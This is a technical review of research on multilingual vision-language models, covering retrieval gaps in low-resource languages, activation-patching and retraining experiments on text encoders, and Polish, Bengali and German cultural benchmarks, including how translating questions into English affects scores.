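MetaCLIP-2 averages 78.1% over six high-resource languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean) and 44.1% over five low-resource ones (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). SigLIP 2 averages 63.3% and 21.7% for the same two groups. Guessing would give 0.1%.

"Low-resource" here means rare in image-text data. The label comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much of a Google collection of 100 billion image-text pairs is in each language. Each of the five makes up less than 0.3% of it. Latvian is not among the 11 languages, and the paper's appendices have no Latvian results. Latvian is probably easier than these five, since both mSigLIP and OpenCLIP H-14 score higher in Latvian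 than in any of them on Babel-ImageNet, even though Latvian has more classes to choose from.

People wrote the XM3600 captions separately in each language, so the captions are not parallel, and differences between them can affect the score gaps between languages. MetaCLIP-2 scores 86.5% in German but 69.4% in English, presumably because the English captions are less specific and easier to confuse. On Flickr30k-200, which is parallel, it scores 80.9% in German and 86.3% in English, and the gap between the two groups of languages is 18 points, compared with 34 on XM3600. Much of that change comes from Hindi, which scores 49.4% on XM3600 and 75.7% on Flickr30k-200. Swahili scores low on both, at 22.1% and 35.3%.

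The way the researchers ran SigLIP 2 may have lowered its scores. It gets only 33.7% in German on XM3600 and 22.5% on Flickr30k-200, although Manea and colleagues found a SigLIP 2 model of the same size as good in German as in English. The older and smaller mSigLIP also beats it in both groups of languages, and scores 86.3% in German. One possible cause is the handling of German's capitalised nouns, but the paper doesn't settle this. The results for MetaCLIP-2 are safer to rely on.

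### Erasing the language signal

One simple explanation for the gap is that a caption's vector encodes the caption's language. Every Swahili vector, for example, might contain the same extra component, which pushes it away from the photographs' vectors.

A caption's vector contains enough information to identify the caption's language. Han and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose among 13 languages using only the vector. On captions from a different collection than its training data, it was right 99.8% of the time for MetaCLIP-2 and 99.7% for SigLIP 2.

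They then used a method called LEACE to erase the record of language from the vectors. LEACE removes the directions that separate the languages, changing the vectors as little as possible, so that no linear classifier (one that adds up weighted numbers from the vector) can identify the language better than chance. A new classifier trained on the erased vectors got only 3 to 5% right. For comparison, they also tried removing 12 random directions. The table shows average Recall@1 in per cent.

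| | MetaCLIP-2, high-resource | MetaCLIP-2, low-resource | SigLIP 2, high-resource | SigLIP 2, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| Language signal erased | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| Random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

When the researchers erased the language signal, the average scores hardly changed, and removing random directions changed them about as much. If the signal had been holding the low-resource captions back, erasing it should have raised their scores. A second method, which removed up to 128 directions, gave the same result, changing scores for low-resource languages by at most 1.5 points.

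There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. When all the candidate captions are in Swahili, a component c that they share adds the same amount to each caption's score. For an image vector u and a caption vector v:

u · (v + c) = u · v + u · c

The last term is the same for every caption, so it can't change which caption ranks first, except slightly when the vectors are rescaled to equal length. Erasing the language signal could have helped only if the signal also varied from caption to caption or distorted their meaning, and the experiment showed no sign of either.

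A shared component could matter much more when a model chooses between captions in different languages, as in Manea and colleagues' test of a correct Azerbaijani caption against an incorrect English one. The erasure experiment doesn't cover that case, so the language signal could still contribute to a bias towards English.

The caption vectors may also carry a language signal that only a more complex classifier could detect. Han and colleagues tried to erase such a signal with a small neural network, but a newly trained classifier could still identify the language of at least 97% of captions from the two original models. Retrieval got worse, and they couldn't tell whether the partial erasure caused this or the network had damaged the vectors in other ways.

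### Swapping a Swahili state for an English one

The fault must arise while the text encoder is processing the caption if it isn't a removable label on the finished vector. MetaCLIP-2's text encoder has 24 layers, and SigLIP 2's has 27. Each token of the caption has a state, a list of about a thousand numbers, and every layer updates each state using the states of other tokens. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the state in the last position, which normally belongs to a marker for the end of the text. A final step called the projection turns that state into the caption's vector, so everything in the caption that matters for retrieval has to reach that state.

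Text encoders commonly take the text vector from the end-of-sentence state. The open dual encoder in *Clipstral* (2026), which Mistral released in November, after Han and colleagues' study, also does this. According to the paper, Clipstral leads open models of up to 4 billion parameters on multilingual retrieval.

Han and colleagues first measured how far a caption's end-of-sentence state is from the state for the English caption of the same photograph. For language L and block ℓ:

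d(L, ℓ) = average over photographs of [1 − cos(h(L, ℓ), h(English, ℓ))]

Here h is the end-of-sentence state after block ℓ, and cos is cosine similarity. The divergence d is 0 if the two states always point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. It is higher for the low-resource languages at every block. After the last block of MetaCLIP-2, it averages 0.52 for the low-resource languages and 0.40 for the other non-English languages. In SigLIP 2, the corresponding averages are 0.70 and 0.56. Even a perfect encoder would show some divergence, because the captions describe the same photograph in different words.

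A larger divergence could be a harmless side effect of using another language. To find out whether it causes the retrieval errors, the researchers used activation patching, which means replacing one internal state while a model is running and seeing how the output changes. For Swahili and MetaCLIP-2, it works like this:

1. Run the English caption of a photograph through the text encoder and save its end-of-sentence state after the 21st block.
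2. Run the Swahili caption of the same photograph through the first 21 blocks.
3. Replace its end-of-sentence state with the saved English one, and leave the states of all the Swahili words as they are.
4. Run the last three blocks and the projection as usual to get a vector.
5. Do this for all 1,000 photographs and repeat the retrieval test.

Recall@1 for Swahili rises from 22.1% to 69.1%. The table gives the percentages for all five low-resource languages in MetaCLIP-2. It also includes versions with a French state and with the average of the states from all six high-resource languages.

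| Caption language | No patch | English state | French state | Average of six states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.1 | 69.1 | 78.7 | 88.0 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 73.5 | 80.4 | 89.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 72.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 73.0 | 82.1 | 88.5 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 79.3 | 84.6 | 91.8 |

Patching in the English state raises the average for the five languages from 44.1% to 73.4%. In SigLIP 2, the same patch three blocks before the end raises it from 21.7% to 66.6%.

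In control experiments, replacing the state with random numbers of the same overall size lowers the low-resource average to 1.6% in MetaCLIP-2 and 3.2% in SigLIP 2, so disturbing the state isn't enough to help. Using the state of an English caption for a different photograph also lowers the averages, to 7.7% and 5.2%. The gains therefore depend on the state having the right content, not just on its looking English. The French results confirm that English is not special. French probably works better because MetaCLIP-2 scores 84.4% with the French captions themselves and only 69.4% with the English ones.

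Some of the improvement comes from having more descriptions of the photograph. Averaging the finished vectors of the six high-resource languages raises MetaCLIP-2's score by 17 points on XM3600, where six people described each photograph, but by only 6 points on Flickr30k-200, where the six captions are translations of a single description. This effect probably contributes a lot to the 88% for Swahili with six averaged states.

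### What patching does and doesn't locate

Swahili captions patched with the end-of-sentence state from their English versions score 69.1%, almost exactly what the English captions score on their own. This match makes the gain less surprising. By the 21st block, the end-of-sentence state already holds most of the English caption's meaning, and the patch replaces whatever the encoder had extracted from the Swahili with that meaning. Patching is not useful as a remedy, since anyone who has an English caption can give it to the model directly, as they would when translating the input.

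It is more useful as a diagnosis. The last three blocks, the projection and the image encoder all work well when they receive a good state, even with Swahili words still in the other positions, so most of the damage must happen before those three blocks.

Patching earlier has little effect. Inserting the English state after the fifth block of MetaCLIP-2 raised the low-resource average only from 44.1% to 45.5%, and a similarly early patch in SigLIP 2 made no difference. The later blocks keep updating the end-of-sentence state from the Swahili words, so an early correction is soon lost.

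These results place the failure in the long middle stretch where the encoder collects the meaning of the words. They can't show whether the word states are poor or the blocks fail to combine them properly. The last blocks must still be adding some usable information from the Bengali words, because Bengali captions with an English state reach 79.3%, 10 points above the English captions alone.

Han and colleagues also patched AltCLIP, mSigLIP and a large NLLB-CLIP model, whose text encoders differ in size and training. The Swahili score rose from 6.5% to 60.8% in AltCLIP, from 25.6% to 61.7% in mSigLIP and from 26.1% to 56.6% in NLLB-CLIP. These patches left only one block to run instead of three, so they come closer to replacing the finished vector and give less information about where the failure begins.

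### Retraining the first blocks

A practical remedy has to work without an English caption. Han and colleagues retrained only the first four blocks of MetaCLIP-2's text encoder and the first three of SigLIP 2's. Their idea was that the later blocks can handle captions in any language if the early blocks give them more familiar input.

They used the language model GLM-5.1 to translate a million English captions into the other ten languages. For each caption, they computed the original encoder's vectors in all 11 languages and averaged them. Training then pulled each language's vector towards the average for its own caption and away from the averages for other captions. It used no images and took about five hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

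The table shows Recall@1 on the 1,000 XM3600 photographs before and after retraining, in per cent.

| Language | MetaCLIP-2, before | MetaCLIP-2, after | SigLIP 2, before | SigLIP 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.1 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 35.7 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 52.9 | 33.6 | 38.5 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 69.0 | 30.2 | 42.7 |
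| Low-resource average | 44.1 | 53.7 | 21.7 | 38.8 |
| High-resource average | 78.1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

The low-resource languages gain an average of 9.6 points in MetaCLIP-2 and 17.1 in SigLIP 2, and the high-resource languages also improve slightly. The end-of-sentence states become more alike too. In MetaCLIP-2, the divergence of the low-resource languages from English after the last block falls from 0.52 to 0.26, even though the researchers changed nothing after the fourth block.

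But a large gap remains, and Swahili in MetaCLIP-2 is still far below the 69.1% it reached with patching. The gains also don't spread to languages left out of training. When the researchers retrained SigLIP 2 on only the six high-resource languages, its low-resource average on a smaller version of the test fell from 38% to 16%. With all 11 languages and otherwise similar settings, it rose to 49%. A model retrained this way without Latvian captions might therefore get worse at Latvian.

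The figures below are the average gains, in percentage points, for the five low-resource languages on other tests. The first three are gains in Recall@1, and the last two are gains in accuracy.

| Test | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| XM3600, all 3,600 photographs | +7.5 | +10.7 |
| Flickr30k-200 | +8.4 | +20.4 |
| XTD-200 (translated COCO captions) | +9.0 | +19.1 |
| Babel-ImageNet | +6.3 | +9.5 |
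| CVQA (questions about local culture) | +1.8 | about 0 |

CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about culturally specific images, is the exception, and scores on it changed little. This may be because dual encoders are not well suited to answering questions. But translated English captions also contain little about local dishes or festivals, so there is no reason to expect training on them to supply such knowledge. In the high-resource languages, SigLIP 2 lost 3.4 points on CVQA.

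In an earlier experiment, Geigle and colleagues left the text encoder as it was and inserted small trainable layers called adapters, with a separate set for each of 16 languages, including Lithuanian, a close relative of Latvian. They trained each set on 100,000 machine-translated captions to give each caption the same vector as its English original. On Babel-ImageNet, Lithuanian accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.3% in an M-CLIP model but only from 35.2% to 36.7% in a small OpenCLIP model. In the OpenCLIP model, Sinhala rose from 3.1% to 38.7%, while German fell by 2 points. Latvian started at 38.5% in that model, so it might gain as little as Lithuanian did.

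Retraining on translated Wikipedia sentences instead of captions lowered the Lithuanian score to 21.8% in the M-CLIP model and 23.0% in the OpenCLIP model. For small-scale retraining like this, sentences that describe something visible seem much more useful than ordinary text.

### Why training leaves the fault there

Patching and retraining can find a fault in a finished model and partly repair it, but they don't show how the fault arose. Han and colleagues name several possible causes, including tokenisation, the amount of training data, and the way training adjusts the encoder.

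Tokenisation may explain part of the gap between English and the five low-resource languages. These languages need 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as English in MetaCLIP-2 and 1.6 to 2.8 times as many in SigLIP 2, where the gap is larger. Truncation is not the reason, since the length limits cut off at most 0.3% of captions in any language. But retraining raised the scores without any change to the tokeniser.

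Languages that are rarer in Google's image-text collection also tend to diverge more from English in the early blocks, which is consistent with the amount of data playing a role. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the training data. When they raised the share of each low-resource language to 1%, retrieval in those languages improved significantly. But they didn't look inside the encoder, so nobody has shown that extra data works by correcting the end-of-sentence state.

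The evidence on retraining also has limits. Han and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and they use the same 1,000 photographs for all the measurements of divergence and patching. The languages also had to pass a check of machine translation quality, which Māori failed. Languages that GLM-5.1 translates badly would have no suitable captions for this kind of training.

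The study covers only dual encoders. Generative VLMs such as Gemma and Qwen don't use SigLIP 2's text encoder. Their backbone processes the question and passes on information from all the tokens instead of compressing it into one state. A generative VLM may also lose the meaning of a Latvian sentence partway through its layers, but testing this would require a separate patching experiment on the backbone.

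## Polish images and questions: when translation into English helps and when it hurts

Retraining a text encoder on translated captions did little to improve answers to questions about local culture. Translating questions about Polish culture into English helps weaker models but usually lowers the scores of stronger ones.

The evidence comes from PoVisLE, a benchmark that Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues published in August 2026 in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*. Polish has far more training data than Latvian, so PoVisLE is better evidence about the effect of cultural content than about data scarcity.

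### Questions written by hand in Polish

PoVisLE has 2,366 questions about 1,117 images. About 70% of the images come from Wikimedia Commons, and nearly 30% come from the annotators' own collections, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Most questions are about Polish art, traditions, geography or history. A fifth are about the Polish language, including idioms, dialects and spelling, and 168 test general image understanding or visual reasoning.

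The annotators wrote every question by hand and tried to make answering take several steps. Their guidelines give the example "Which sport is this man's wife known for?", asked about a photograph that doesn't show the sport. A model has to:

1. recognise the man,
2. recall who his wife is,
3. recall which sport she is known for.

A model could describe the photograph perfectly and still fail at any of these steps.

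Of the questions, 36% are multiple choice, 37% are yes/no and 27% are open-ended. The model sees each multiple-choice question several times, with the options shifted by one place each time, and must answer correctly every time. An open answer must match an accepted answer exactly, including Polish diacritics and, where it matters, capital letters.

In one of the paper's examples, the model must name the dynasty of the king on a banknote, using one word in the nominative case. The right answer is *Jagiellonowie*. Naming the dynasty in English ("Jagiellonian dynasty") or in a full Polish sentence counts as wrong.

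The overall score is the average accuracy across the three question types. Random guessing gets 0.38% on multiple choice, 50% on yes/no and 0% on open questions, for an overall score of 16.79%. The table gives results in per cent on the 1,960 questions held out for testing.

| Model | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 65.94 | 83.89 | 64.51 | 71.45 |
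| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 64.07 | 80.53 | 55.72 | 66.78 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 62.52 | 78.71 | 56.55 | 65.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 61.28 | 80.53 | 54.89 | 65.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.45 | 76.89 | 42.45 | 58.60 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45.26 | 77.59 | 51.91 | 58.25 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 23.64 | 53.50 | 15.42 | 30.85 |
| Random guessing | 0.38 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 16.79 |

An open model comes first, but the comparison with the closed models isn't quite fair. With reasoning on, Qwen and Gemma could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were limited to 64. Without reasoning, both open models score about 7 points below the closed ones. Claude Sonnet 5 also declined to answer 7% of the open questions. Some of these refusals may be due to a policy against identifying people in photographs rather than a lack of knowledge.

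LLaVA-PLLuM comes last of the 16 models and configurations tested, although it was made for Polish. Statkiewicz, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues relied on machine-translated data to train it (*Annotation-Efficient Vision-Language Model Adaptation to the Polish Language Using the LLaVA Framework*, 2026).

A second Polish benchmark also shows very large differences between models. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about images, divided equally among history and culture, contemporary life, and geography. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, got between 82% and 85% right in each category, while Mistral 3.2 24B, an open model, got between 7% and 17%.

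### Cultural knowledge grows with the model

The table shows accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Qwen3.5, which lets us compare visual perception with knowledge. The last three columns show results for the same models with reasoning.

| Category | 9B | 27B | 397B | 9B, reasoning | 27B, reasoning | 397B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | 78.8 | 83.1 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 86.6 |
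| Art and entertainment | 26.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 36.0 | 41.1 | 60.4 |
| Culture and tradition | 34.8 | 46.8 | 64.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Geography and nature | 40.5 | 47.8 | 61.3 | 44.9 | 52.7 | 71.1 |
| History and society | 39.9 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 79.6 |
| Polish language | 35.2 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 48.3 | 61.7 | 71.8 |

The smallest model gets 79% of the image-understanding questions right, and the largest does only 3 points better without reasoning. Between the same two models, the average for art, culture, geography and history rises from 35% to 59%. With reasoning, image understanding gains 7 points and the average of the four cultural categories gains 27.

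Image understanding had less room to improve, but its errors still fell by a smaller proportion. With reasoning, going from the smallest model to the largest removes about a third of the errors in image understanding and half of those in the cultural categories. Image understanding has at most 118 questions, so even a 7-point gain there could be due to chance.

The largest model uses only about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 27B model uses, but it scores 14 points higher on the cultural categories without reasoning. This would make sense if the extra parameters mostly store facts, though the models' training may also differ.

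### Removing the image or the question

Kołos and colleagues repeated the test on six of the best models and configurations, first without the image and then without the question. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5 397B with reasoning, in per cent.

| Input | Multiple choice | Yes/no | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 65.94 | 83.89 | 64.51 | 71.45 |
| Question only | 29.08 | 54.20 | 12.11 | 31.80 |
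| Image and answer options only | 55.99 | 51.54 | 0.00 | 35.84 |

Across the six, removing the image lowers the overall score by 32 to 48 points, so the questions clearly require it. This is partly because the annotators tested questions on 11 models without the images while building the benchmark, and rewrote or dropped those the models could answer.

Removing the question lowers the six models' multiple-choice scores by only 5 to 17 points. Often only one option fits the picture, so a model can pick it without being told what to look for. High multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that a model understood the Polish question. The open questions are better evidence, because no model answered any of them correctly from the image alone.

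### The same 465 questions in Polish, English and German

The translation experiment used 465 questions, 15 from each of 31 subcategories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, translated them into English and German, and people corrected the translations. The models being tested could answer multiple-choice and yes/no questions in the language of the prompt, but they had to answer open questions in Polish, even when the question was in English or German.

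Translating Latvian tweets gave unclear results because the models could hardly do the task in either language. Here every model scores well above random guessing. The table shows each model's overall accuracy in Polish (%) and the change after translation into English, in percentage points.

| Model | Polish | Change in English | Change in German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, with reasoning | 75.16 | −7.04 | −7.01 |
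| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 72.51 | −0.48 | −0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.94 | −3.00 | −3.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.35 | +2.06 | −4.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.96 | −3.82 | −4.92 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 61.89 | −1.33 | −6.25 |
| GLM-4.6V | 61.72 | −5.41 | −3.69 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with reasoning | 56.65 | +1.70 | −1.37 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 50.83 | +1.01 | −0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 49.54 | +2.23 | −0.09 |
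| LLaVA-Bielik 11B | 40.44 | −1.42 | −3.50 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 39.88 | +1.79 | +0.93 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 39.54 | +2.11 | −1.88 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.75 | +8.29 | +6.08 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 36.08 | +2.97 | +0.98 |
| LLaVA-PLLuM 12B | 34.80 | −1.90 | −1.72 |

All the models that score above 60% in Polish do worse in English, except GPT-5.4. Those below 60% all do better in English, apart from LLaVA-Bielik and LLaVA-PLLuM, the two built for Polish. Qwen ranks first in Polish, but Gemma 4 leads in English with 72%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 70%.

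With 465 questions, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. In English, only the gain of Qwen3.5 9B and the losses of GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.5 397B with reasoning are larger than that. GPT-5.4's 2-point gain could also be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single result, particularly within the Qwen3.5 family. As those models get larger, the change in English goes from +8 to +1 to −1 without reasoning, and from +2 to +2 to −7 with it.

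### Weak Polish and lost wording

The simplest explanation for the small models' gains is that they read English better than Polish. Qwen3.5 9B also gains 6 points when the questions are in German, another language with plenty of training text. With reasoning, it gains only 2 points from English and nothing from German, perhaps because it can work out the meaning of the Polish question, or translate it, before answering.

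This doesn't explain why strong models lose points. They may lose some because the translation drops useful wording. Eight of the 31 subcategories are about the Polish language, so 120 of the 465 questions concern things like spelling, idioms and regional words, which can be hard to carry over into English. But for these questions alone to account for Qwen's 7-point loss, its score on them would have to fall by about 27 points. The published results for the translated questions are not broken down by category, so this can't be checked.

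Models also do better in the original language on other benchmarks. *CulturALL* (2026), a text benchmark in 14 languages, reports 36.4% accuracy with English translations, 8.08% lower than with the original prompts. Its authors suspect that translation loses some of the cultural context. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) translated questions about videos but left the videos unchanged, and accuracy was usually highest in the video's own language.

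A strong model may also find local facts more easily when the question is in the language in which it learned them. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate this effect from general skill in the language. They gave about 80 language models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages, including Polish. Some questions required local knowledge and some did not. They estimated each model's ability θ and each question's difficulty b from the formula

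probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

and then compared abilities:

global gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

local gap = the same difference, on questions about local culture

knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

For the group of five languages that includes Polish, the global gap averages −0.76 and the local gap −0.07. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the global gap lowers this to 32% in the local language, and the local gap lowers it to 48%. The models are generally worse in the local language, but this disadvantage almost disappears on local questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language gives better access to local knowledge. Translation into English would then help a model with weak Polish and hurt one with strong Polish.

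Translation itself may also explain the difference. The general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the cultural questions were translated from the local language into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it would lower local-language scores on the general questions and English scores on the cultural ones. This would produce the same pattern even if neither language gives the models better access to knowledge. The researchers had native speakers remove bad English translations, but small losses of meaning could remain.

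Some local facts may rarely appear in English. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from several cultures, looked for direct evidence in English for the answers to 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. Translating the questions brought modest gains, but translation can't supply an obscure local fact that a model hasn't learned.

### Polish answers and strict spelling

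Models must answer open questions in Polish even when the questions are in English or German, which makes the translated test harder. Having to switch languages could lower the English and German scores of every model, including those that gained from translation.

Answering in the wrong language probably isn't the main reason for Qwen's 7-point loss. Open answers count for a third of the overall score, so their accuracy would have to fall by 21 points to cause the whole loss. With the original Polish questions, Qwen3.5 397B with reasoning used the wrong language in only 1% of its open answers. Nobody has published the rate for English questions. It could be much higher, but it would have to reach about one in five to explain the whole loss.

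Some smaller models have more trouble even when the question is in Polish. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B used the wrong language in 13% of its open answers and the 27B model in 9%. (Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled these errors, so the figures are approximate.)

Strict spelling rules affect scores even less. PoVisLE accepts *powstanie warszawskie* (the Warsaw Uprising) but rejects it with capital letters, which are wrong in standard Polish. PUMA normally ignores capitals and reduces each word to its dictionary form, so it would accept both versions. But only 3% of the open answers on PoVisLE contain spelling errors. Even if all of them were otherwise right, accepting them would raise the average model's overall score by about 1 point. The same rules apply to the English and German tests, so they can explain a change in scores only if translation makes models spell worse.

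Scoring rules can distort the gap between languages much more when they treat the languages differently. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) found this problem in its own test of maths and science questions in six Indian languages. The scoring program looked for the exact text of the correct option, but translation sometimes changed that text, for instance by adding a space to "6cm". This fault accounted for at least 5.7 points of Qwen2.5-VL 32B's 15.5-point drop from English.

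### Models that recognise a bird but don't know its German name

Translating a question doesn't help a model that can't name the answer in the required language. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, found this problem even in German, which has much more training text than Polish. They asked open models from 2024 and early 2025 to name animals, plants, celebrities, sights, cars and supermarket products. Some pictures showed things found in Germany, and others showed things from the United States or known worldwide. Three language models judged the answers by meaning rather than exact wording.

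The table shows how often, in per cent, five models correctly named the animals in the German set. The prompts for the scientific and German names were in German.

| Model | Scientific name | English name | German name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.3 | 56.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60.7 | 59.3 | 28.1 |
| Pixtral 12B | 52.5 | 40.7 | 20.6 |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 49.2 | 39.7 | 18.0 |
| Ovis 1.6 9B | 37.0 | 47.3 | 37.7 |

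Qwen2.5-VL recognises most of the animals, since it can give their scientific names, but it gives the right German name for only a quarter of them. A test that accepted only German answers would greatly underestimate how well it recognises animals.

Peinl and Tischler then asked, without pictures, about a few animals and plants that the models had named correctly only in Latin. Llama could give *Fringilla coelebs* as the scientific name of the *Buchfink* (chaffinch), but could not translate the Latin or English name into German. For "mallard", it made up the German word *Maulwasserente*. Its language-model backbone gave the same answers when tested alone, which suggests that the fault came from training on text rather than images. Peinl and Tischler report only five such examples, but the results for Ovis fit the same explanation. Ovis's backbone, Gemma 2 9B, also lost much less accuracy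 than Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2 7B on Latvian reading comprehension.

Changing the language of the question made little difference for German celebrities, because Qwen2.5-VL, the best model in this category, didn't recognise most of them. It named 18% when asked in German and 17% when asked in English, compared with 91% and 93% of international celebrities. Some of the Germans may be obscure even in Germany, and the researchers didn't test how many a German would know.

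### Bengali culture in four languages and five dialects

Tests in Bengali (also called Bangla) can show whether translation into any other language helps, or only translation into English. For *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions and captions in Bengali for 1,152 images of Bengali food, history, politics, films and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the text into English, Hindi and Urdu. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three ways of prompting. Random guessing would get 25%.

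| Model | Bengali | English | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.6 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.1 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini (closed) | 61.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 52.3 |

On average, models score 2 points higher in English than in Bengali, 3 points lower in Hindi and 7 points lower in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu have close historical links with Bengali, but that doesn't make up for whatever the models lose in those languages. The gains from English are about as large as those most weaker models make on PoVisLE. No model loses much in English, but the test doesn't include a large open model like Qwen3.5 397B, so it can't show whether the Polish reversal also happens in Bengali.

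The researchers also tested five regional dialects: Barishal, Chittagong, Noakhali, Rangpur and Sylhet. Accuracy on the questions was an average of 2 points lower than in standard Bengali, a small but statistically significant drop. Caption scores fell much more. A language model used as a judge gave GPT-4.1-mini's captions 56 out of 100 in standard Bengali and 41 in the dialects. This may be because a model can use the answer options to answer a question it only partly understands, but has to write the dialect itself to produce a caption.

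A language model fine-tuned on dialect text wrote the dialect versions, so some of the drop could come from unnatural wording. Native speakers checked only 90 samples in each dialect and found most of them flawless.

Accuracy depends much more on the subject of the question than on the language. Averaged over all models, languages and dialects, accuracy without worked examples is 77% for food but only 34% for media and films. Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that missing cultural knowledge is the main obstacle. The differences between subjects are only rough evidence for this, because the wrong options may also be harder to rule out in some subjects. Models also score lower on nature (52%) than on history (61%), although nature should need less cultural knowledge.

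The individual errors support their conclusion more directly. Of 94 faulty outputs in Bengali and English, 40 named the wrong person or thing and 29 described the picture but missed its cultural meaning. Gemma 3 27B, for example, described a plate of *fuchka*, a popular Bangladeshi snack, as "Indian street food". Another 11 outputs were in the wrong language, and 10 of these came from prompts that asked for Bengali.

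## Food and objects from many cultures: what happens when the missing knowledge is supplied

In the Bengali tests, Gemma 3 27B called *fuchka* "Indian street food", an error that could have several causes. The model may never have learned about fuchka, or it may have learned about it from text but be unable to recognize it in an image. If the question was in a language the model processes poorly, it may also have misinterpreted the question. Adding the missing fact to the prompt can help distinguish these causes.

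The results depend heavily on which text is added. Open models get nearly everything right when the text contains the answer. Descriptions of unfamiliar objects made many 2024 models worse, and passages from an automatic search help mainly the weaker models.

### Yes/no questions about unfamiliar objects

*CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,060 yes/no questions about photographs of culture-specific concepts. All the questions are in English, so the results don't depend on a model's command of other languages. The concepts come from lists that speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese had drawn up for earlier datasets. For each language, the researchers kept the 40 concepts with articles in the fewest editions of Wikipedia. The *thavil*, a South Indian drum, has articles in 11 languages, compared with 267 for the cat.

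Some questions name the object in the photograph. For example, a photograph of a *noken*, a woven Papuan bag that people hang from the head, comes with a question asking whether there is a noken in the image. Other questions name a lookalike, such as a question about *injera*, an Ethiopian flatbread, paired with a photograph of *ugali*, an East African porridge. To find hard lookalikes, the researchers ran candidates through the VLM PaliGemma and favoured those it was likely to accept by mistake. The right answer is "no" for 65% of the questions.

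The comparison is POPE, an older set of yes/no questions about common objects. The scores in the table are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers. Always answering "no" would score about 39 on CROPE and 33 on POPE. The last column shows how often a model correctly answered both the "yes" and the "no" questions about a photograph.

| Model | Common objects (POPE) | Culture-specific objects (CROPE) | "Yes" answers on CROPE | Both kinds right |
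|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 82.2 | 62.3 | 61% | 38% |
| Molmo 7B | 83.9 | 62.5 | 67% | 43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 85.9 | 64.5 | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 86.9 | 74.1 | 58% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 85.1 | 79.1 | 43% | 65% |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 88.7 | 88.9 | 38% | 82% |

The first three models score 20 or 21 points lower on the culture-specific objects. They also answer "yes" far too often. "Yes" is the right answer to 35% of the questions, but Molmo gives it 67% of the time, so at least 31% of its answers are a "yes" to something that isn't in the photograph.

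Unfamiliar objects may not be the only reason for the drop. POPE's wrong objects are things that often appear in the same kind of scene, such as a fork when the image shows a table without one. CROPE's wrong objects look like the one in the image, which makes them harder to reject even when both are familiar. A fairer comparison would include common Western objects that look alike, such as crumpets and pancakes.

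Size helped some models more than others. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 86.3 on CROPE, slightly above its score on POPE. Molmo 72B scored only 71.4 on CROPE.

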